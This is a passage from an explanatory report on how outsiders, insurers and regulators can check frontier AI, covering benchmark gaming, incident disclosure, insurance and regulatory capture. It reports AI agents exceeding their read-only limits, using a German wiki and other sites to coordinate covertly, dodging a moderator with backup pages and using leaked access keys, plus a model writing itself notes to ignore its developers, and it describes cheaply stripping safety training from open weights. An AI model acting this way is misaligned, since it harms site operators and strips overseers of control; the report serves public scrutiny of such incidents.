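The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could test privately and that they had published this policy in March 2024. They also objected that versions of a model differ in quality, so choosing the best one is not just luck. This is partly fair, and votes cast after release gradually correct a lucky score. But readers of the leaderboard could not see how many versions a developer had tested for each entry. Meta's case was worse, because the version of Llama 4 that reached second place was not the one Meta released, which later entered in 32nd place. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed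 their rules. They have since begun selling evaluations to AI companies, including some whose models they rank.

Benchmarks with fixed questions have a different weakness, called contamination. If the questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI paid software developers to screen in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI re-examined rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a reader could not tell whether a score was too high or too low.

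Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, but the public has to trust whoever keeps them. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after this announcement. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell them.

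The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model, the computing time and the set of problems had all changed since December, so this score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders could not rule out cheating, which a public test was supposed to let them do.

### Best performance and reliable performance

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, measures how often models fail at easy things, whereas most benchmarks measure what models can do at their best. (It is a different test from the older and much harder *Humanity's Last Exam*.) Its 544 questions are simple for people, but each began as a question that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model also got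 repeated tries and close variants right.

The gap matters most for agents, which have to get many steps right. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake 74% of the time and a hundred steps only 5% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic, since real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes. But a high score on single questions is still a poor guide to how well a model will do on long tasks.

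For dangerous abilities, a model's best performance matters more than its average. A model that gives usable instructions for a weapon in 1% of attempts looks safe on average, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore report how many attempts were allowed and whether the score is based on the best attempt or all of them.

### What outsiders found on the web

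In late August 2026 a small group of researchers searched the internet for traces of AI agents acting without permission. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. On 4 September they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, an old German wiki for programmers. Blumenthal cites their site in his letter to OpenAI for the figure of "nearly 20,000 posts", which seems to be their count rounded up.

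OpenAI had given the agents timed research questions, and they were supposed to read the web without writing to it. The agents found that the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request a browser uses to read a page. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. According to programmer Simon Willison's timeline, a moderator began cleaning up on 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ."

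The researchers traced the posts to OpenAI without the company's help. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents used names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither proves the link, because anyone can type a false name and many companies rent Microsoft's computers. The timing was better evidence, since visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June and the agents stopped abruptly the next day. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

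The reports that OpenAI and METR published in August on the Hugging Face attack did not mention the wiki. METR could hardly have found it in its inquiry with Redwood Research, because nearly all of the inquiry's data came from after the last known edits to the wiki, on 2 July. OpenAI had less excuse, since officials there had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Seetharaman and Satter. They also report that some staff who wanted a wider investigation met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

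OpenAI said it had seen the episode as "similar to the ones we'd shared," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had treated such behaviour as a research matter to describe in publications, and it said there was no clear standard for reporting it. This may explain why the company's researchers saw little new in the episode, but not why nobody told the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said that its operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI had not been in touch.

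The researchers had put their data online, and others used it to look for more. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told the agent to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers soon had a list of at least 14 sites.

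Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that by 9 September six sets of investigators had each found more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had collected credible reports of 23. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had used access keys that people had carelessly left online to download crime figures from an FBI site. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the figures were already public.

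These lists are less certain than the original find. Reuters could not verify every site, and most had only a handful of posts. Volunteers had not traced most of the sites on their own list to any company. Outsiders could also see only what the agents had left in public, not the reasoning behind it. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx said.

Still, the volunteers obtained information that a member of Congress had failed to get from OpenAI. On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained to its chief executive that the company had not released its logs or said how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation. Two days later, anyone could download thousands of the agents' messages.

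The discovery also seems to have changed what OpenAI discloses. The company promised a reporting policy the day after the researchers published, and on 16 September it released one and disclosed six more incidents. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. Outsiders could not have found that case, because the instructions were in the model's own working notes. Under the policy, OpenAI aims to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). More complex cases have no such deadline. These include many that involve other organisations, and might well have included the wiki.

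### What would let more people check

The researchers who found the wiki needed no permission because they read only public pages. People who test the models directly have less freedom, because developers' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Testers who try may lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

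People who test AI systems still had only patchy legal protection in 2026. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not stop a company from suing testers or closing their accounts. The policy may also not cover testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide, because that is not really a security flaw. Some companies protect testers who follow their rules, but those rules can exclude the tests most likely to embarrass the company. A law could protect people who test any company's system, as long as it defined good faith narrowly enough that thieves could not claim to be researchers.

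Open weights would let testers do much more. Anyone who can download a model can run the same test as often as they like, study its inner workings and keep a copy that the developer cannot change. This comes closest to the conditions under which people checked the Riemann proof. Releasing weights is an established practice, although the leading American developers do not release those of their strongest models.

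Open weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that they could strip most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200 with a single graphics processor. Developers have worked on sturdier safeguards since, but they cannot recall a model once people have copied it. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, better public checking would not be worth that risk. Nor do open weights let the public check models that a company only uses internally, and such a model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

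Public incident logs would let people look for patterns across companies without access to any model, but the existing logs are unreliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. The monitor has two entries for the same incident, in which AI agents took over the German wiki in May 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone using this log to count incidents by year would include the takeover twice, both times in the wrong year.

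Reports from developers could be more accurate, but the rules on what they must report have gaps. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A log that nobody can edit afterwards, like the public logs of website certificates, could show that a company had not deleted an incident, but not that it had entered every incident.

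Cryptography could help with a narrower problem, which is how to prove that a stated model got a stated score without revealing the model. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to that exact model.
2. It runs the test and publishes the questions and the model's answers.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a short file which shows that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers but reveals nothing else about the weights.
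4. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

The method works, but it is slow. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, took just under 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's frontier models. At that speed, proving the results of a test with 1,000 short answers would take about ten days on one machine. Proving the work of an agent that runs for hours would take much longer.

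A faster alternative is to use special chips that run the test in a sealed part of the processor and sign a statement of which model and test they ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, demonstrated this with a small open model. The public then has to trust the chip maker and the security of the sealed part. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract the secret keys from such a machine, given physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers has that physical access.

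Either method would have shown whether the Llama 4 that people voted for was the one Meta released. But neither shows that a test is any good, or rules out that a developer ran it 27 times and published a proof of only the best result. To prevent this selective reporting, the developer would have to announce each test in a public log before running it and then publish every result.

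## Would insurers watch the risk because their own money is at stake?

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money if it underestimates the danger. Volunteers who check AI systems lose little if they miss something, and auditors who do so usually keep their fee. Some legal scholars therefore want insurers to do much of the checking.

### How the argument works

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it harms. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's agents will do $500 million of damage. It expects to pay $5 million a year on average, and charges a little more to cover its costs and profit. If the chance is really 3%, it should expect to pay $15 million and will lose money over time. It therefore has reason to do four things:

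1. It examines the developer before it sets a price.
2. It charges less if the developer has good safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to adopt them.
3. It makes some safeguards a condition of cover.
4. It keeps watching while the policy runs, and refuses to renew if the risk becomes too great.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), because both have to monitor behaviour and judge which precautions are worthwhile. Insurers have also enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

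However, a company that knows someone else will pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the care the company stops taking. Insurers can limit the problem by making the company pay part of each loss.

In his AI Frontiers essay, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes mandatory insurance in place of auditors hired by developers. Under his plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would hire the specialists who examine the developers. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, but a new frontier training run or a release of model weights would trigger a new assessment. A developer that could not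 afford its premium would have to change its plans, which Weil regards as the system working properly.

The developer would still choose its insurer and could look for a lenient one. Weil answers that a lenient insurer would pay for its mistakes. This is true only if the law makes the developer pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a court decided that a developer owed nothing for what its agents did unprompted, the developer's insurer would owe nothing either.

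### Boilers and reactors

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Its inspectors regularly checked the boilers it insured for cracks, corrosion and faulty safety valves. A repair cost far less than an explosion, so the insurer and the owner both gained from a strict inspection.

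Reliable figures comparing insured and uninsured boilers are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence how many explosions the company prevented. Private inspection alone was not enough. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state responded with legal standards for boilers. Many states now accept inspections by insurers' qualified staff in place of their own, so insurers help enforce the law.

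Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI because a single accident could cost more than any insurer could pay. Private insurers would not offer unlimited cover for reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped what the industry would owe. Operators now buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all US reactor owners contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining damage.

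Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent and recommends a similar scheme for AI. Developers would owe compensation up to a limit whether or not they had been careless, and would have to insure against that liability. But the nuclear scheme has had only a modest test. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the operators have never had to contribute to the shared layer.

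The cap also means that operators do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, so the industry's safety record cannot be due to insurance alone. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. A mutual insurer owned by the operators covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that operators accept this scrutiny from their peers because a serious accident at one plant could lead the public or the government to close them all.

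INPO's influence depended partly on the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the chief executive left in 1988. Peer inspection can also fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and federal inspectors had missed.

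AI developers would find it harder to inspect one another than American nuclear utilities did. Most of those utilities sold power in separate regions when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they could share what they knew without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and much of the information an inspector would need is valuable to a competitor.

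### Insurers that priced without watching

Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data theft, have a much weaker record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) cite this record in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* to question whether insurance would make AI safer. According to Allen's summary of their research in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security, required few security measures of their customers and did not enforce them consistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance the criminals.

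Other assessments are similar. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), from a Washington think tank, found that the market had grown to more than $14 billion in annual premiums but that its underwriting (assessing and pricing risks) still fell short of what policymakers expected. A report described by Agency Checklists found that underwriting helps security chiefs argue for a bigger budget but has not led to meaningful improvement across the economy.

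*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, is more favourable and argues that insurers' questionnaires and discounts for good safeguards have improved security at many companies. Both accounts could be right, since a questionnaire can persuade an honest company to fix a weakness but fail to catch a dishonest or careless one. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to an electronics company, International Control Services. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers learned only after a ransomware attack that this was largely untrue.

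Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits over their decisions also did little monitoring. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in this business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and found that insurers tried to charge riskier companies more but seldom watched what managers did or pressed them to change. Managers choose the policy and benefit from it, while shareholders pay the premium, so an insurer that interfered could easily lose the client. An AI developer's managers might avoid a demanding insurer for the same reason.

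Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often fail to control moral hazard or to coordinate with each other. Some underprice risks to gain customers, and some help clients avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

Underpricing can happen even when every insurer is honest. Suppose covering a developer will cost $10 million a year on average, and five insurers make independent estimates that are typically off by $3 million. The lowest estimate will be about $6.5 million on average, and the developer will probably choose it. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced insurers raise their bids to allow for it, but insurers gain experience slowly when losses are rare. If a large claim has a 1% chance each year, an insurer that charges too little has about a 90% chance of going ten years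 without one, and its staff could earn bonuses throughout for what looked like good judgement.

For insurers, frontier AI resembles cyber risk more than boilers, because the technology changes quickly and they can see little of it. Allen cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that the market could not properly evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to some of them and public tests had become too easy. Weil replies that insurers can set a cautious price without knowing the exact risk, as they did for early satellites and reactors. Developers that were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to share more information. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would give up valuable secrets only if the extra charge were large.

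### The AI market in 2025 and 2026

So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk instead of policing it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability cover if they arise from generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

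Allen reports that by September more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. Some insurers may never use them. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an unfounded allegation. In November, Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that insurers were still removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if insurers decide they need more of that evidence.

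Many other policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in policies that weren't designed for such agents. An insurer that hasn't noticed it covers a risk is unlikely to inspect it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly covered some threats, excluded others and left others unmentioned. A fourth group fell outside what private insurers could normally cover.

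Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, think worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. A small specialist market already exists. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million.

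These amounts are small beside what a frontier developer could owe. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Anthropic also warns in its stock market filing that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that the insured company owns. A captive may help a company save for future losses, but unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, they lose no money if the company is careless.

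The attack on Hugging Face has not yet tested the insurance market. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, found no public record of a claim by OpenAI or Hugging Face after the inquiries in August. Many cyber policies require a human intruder, or malicious code that a human deployed, so Hugging Face's insurer could argue that its policy does not cover the attack. OpenAI's policy might not cover agents that acted outside their instructions. Allen reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

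### A standard with insurance attached

AIUC comes closest to Underwriters Laboratories' original combination of testing and insurance. In July 2025 it launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, along with audits and liability cover (Insurance Journal, 2025). An agent must pass an audit and quarterly tests to keep its certificate. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk."

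AIUC's own incentive is weaker than this suggests. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says that AIUC earns commission on policies sold by partner insurers and does not bear the full risk itself. Part of the commission is contingent, which in insurance usually means that it depends on how profitable the policies are. AIUC may therefore lose income if it certifies bad agents, but its partners would pay most of the claims. AIUC also writes the standard and accredits the auditors, so customers cannot rely on a separate body for either.

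AIUC also has a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, whose members already examine companies' security controls. This could bring in more auditors with established professional duties. AIUC helps fund AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage that promotes audits of frontier AI. AIUC could gain business if governments adopted AVERI's proposals, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

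AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies sell or use, such as those of the voice software company ElevenLabs, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What the policy limit leaves out

Even a much larger market would give insurers little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because every policy limits what they pay. Suppose a developer faces the two risks below each year, and its insurer will pay at most $2 billion for either.

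| Event | Chance | Damage | Expected damage | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Total | | | $1.01 billion | $12 million |

The insurer expects to pay about 1.2% of the expected harm. It would demand a $5 million precaution that prevented the serious accident, since that would save it $10 million. If a precaution with the same price prevented the catastrophe instead, the insurer would save only $2 million and would not demand it, even though society would save $1 billion. Raising the limit tenfold, to $20 billion, would increase the insurer's share of the expected harm to only about 3%.

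Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in the most extreme losses than a paid auditor does. He replies that many precautions, such as tighter security and better containment, help prevent small break-ins as well as disasters. This is true, but it gives insurers a reason to demand only fairly cheap precautions. Suppose better containment halved both risks in the table. The insurer would save $6 million and society $505 million, so the insurer would demand the containment if it cost $5 million but not if it cost $50 million. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version that produces claims. For example, a model that could help someone start a pandemic might never cause a minor outbreak first.

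Trout would design the mandate around catastrophes instead of routine accidents, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies reasons to prevent routine ones. The main developers would all buy cover from one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned, and the law would forbid a developer to rely on a captive, an insurer that it alone owns. The specialist insurer would have no competitors to underbid, and it would gain more from safety research than any one developer. In work published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this with fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood benefits when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next.

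A single insurer's mistakes would affect the whole industry, and developers that owned it might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from an insurance mandate, though AIUC did not fund the research.

### Who could pay for a catastrophe?

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. Supporters of insurance have four main ideas for handling losses that large, and other industries have tried versions of three of them.

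| Proposal | How it works | Record elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Government backstop | The state pays part of the losses above a threshold | The US terrorism scheme, created in 2002, paid nothing in its first two decades |
| Pooled cover | Every developer contributes if one causes a catastrophe | US reactor owners have shared liability since the 1970s but have never had to pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs | The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid about $196 million in 2020 |
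| Punitive damages for near misses | A court makes a developer pay for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it did | No comparable system exists |

A backstop would help victims, but it could make developers and insurers less careful if taxpayers took over losses too early. Allen therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first. He cites figures for a possible AI version from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC. Insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, and an industry pool would add tens of billions. The report argues that private cover could reach the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

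Pooling would give each developer a financial reason to care whether its competitors are safe. But the US nuclear industry spreads the cost over roughly a hundred reactors, while six AI developers would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to fill a $20 billion pool. Allen also warns that a failure in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, so the rules would have to define in advance which losses count as one event.

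Catastrophe bonds avoid the risk that the insurer cannot pay, because a separate company holds the investors' money from the start. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that the developer would pay the investors regular interest, much like a premium, and that the government could make the bonds a condition of the developer's licence. The difficulty is again defining which disasters trigger payment. Critics complained that the conditions of the pandemic bonds were so strict that the money arrived only after COVID-19 had spread around the world.

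Of the four, only punitive damages for near misses would charge a developer for a catastrophe before it happened. If an escape by AI agents did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the court would add about $1 billion. The court would have to estimate that chance, and there is no agreed method for doing so. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and these would be a thousand times the harm. Weil therefore still wants public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and pay if those were false.

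## Can government regulators hold the public's trust?

Insurance leaves the worst disasters largely uncovered, so governments will probably have to deal with them. Unlike auditors, volunteers and insurers, governments can also force a company to hand over records, make its staff testify, keep a product off the market, and punish the company or its managers. METR and Redwood Research could do none of this when they examined OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI could set the dates of the examination and exclude its safeguards from it.

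Such powers also give companies and politicians a strong reason to try to control the people who hold them.

### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and turn it to their own benefit, for example by getting rules that keep competitors out. They succeed because they have few members, each with a lot at stake. Suppose a lenient safety rule saves six AI developers $100 million each per year and exposes 300 million people to extra risk equivalent to a $3 loss each. The rule costs the public $900 million, more than the $600 million it saves the developers. The developers can still get the rule they want, because each can profitably spend millions on lobbying, while hardly anyone will write a letter over $3.

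Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States tended to allow heavier loads where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances.

Capture can also happen without any deal, because a regulator may know only what the company tells it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1991 how a firm gains when an agency keeps quiet about what it has learned, so a legislature has to give the agency an incentive to report honestly. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the opposite problem in 2010, in which companies send an agency more material than its staff can read. OpenAI's 50 petabytes of records could overwhelm almost any agency.

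Staff who move between a regulator and the industry may also favour a future employer, though the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who left the SEC for firms that defend companies had, if anything, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. Few people know frontier AI policy well, and they often change jobs. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

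Lobbyists can weaken a law before any regulator applies it. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators in 2025 cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

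Politicians can also direct a regulator for their own purposes. The public has no more reason to rely on an agency that serves a president than on one captured by an industry.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people diagnose capture too readily. A weak rule may come from an honest disagreement or a lack of staff. They wanted evidence that the industry had pushed for the result and that the public was worse off for it.

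### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe to sell in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work because it has too few engineers to do everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

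The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions of the 737, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its report in September 2020. It found failures at both Boeing and the FAA:

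- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.
- Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful.
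- In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
- FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over how well the aircraft's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart.
- After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

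The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. Experts appointed by the transport secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation worked well overall and that the MAX would not necessarily have been safer if the FAA had done all the work itself. This is possible, because FAA engineers would still have depended on Boeing for much of the evidence. But a Boeing manager would not have decided their promotions, and the engineers whom the FAA overruled had seen some of the problems.

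The evidence fits regulatory capture through information and working relationships better than it fits bribery. The people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX worked for Boeing, while the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings at least worked for firms separate from the plants they audited.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, barred managers from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The agency had already begun inspecting every new MAX itself before delivery. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not replaced four bolts, though nobody died. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, a penalty that cost Boeing far more than most fines. In September 2025, the agency let Boeing approve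 some of its own finished aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

### Why the accident investigators are separate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It can enter the site, take the wreckage, copy records and demand testimony. It then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a rule.

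Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department's own agencies might have contributed to an accident the board was investigating. The board has five members, at most three from one political party, who serve five-year terms.

A fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988 led the NTSB to recommend smoke detectors in holds of that type. The FAA refused in 1993, mainly because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the aircraft down in Florida, killing 110 people. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require detectors as one of the causes. An investigator inside the FAA would have had to blame the agency's own managers. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB again listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

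The board has less reason than the FAA to be lenient with a manufacturer, because it never approved the aircraft. It also has less to offer a manufacturer, because it cannot grant a licence or withhold a fine. By its own count, more than 80% of its recommendations have led to acceptable action. That figure does not account for each recommendation's importance, so the FAA's refusal to require smoke detectors would count as a single failure.

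The NTSB still relies on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who help establish the facts, though they may not take part in the analysis. A 1999 RAND study warned that these companies had a conflict of interest because they could face huge lawsuits. Federal law reduces this conflict a little by barring the board's reports as evidence in damages suits. The board is also less independent of the White House than it once seemed. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued to get his job back.

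### Should AI have an accident board?

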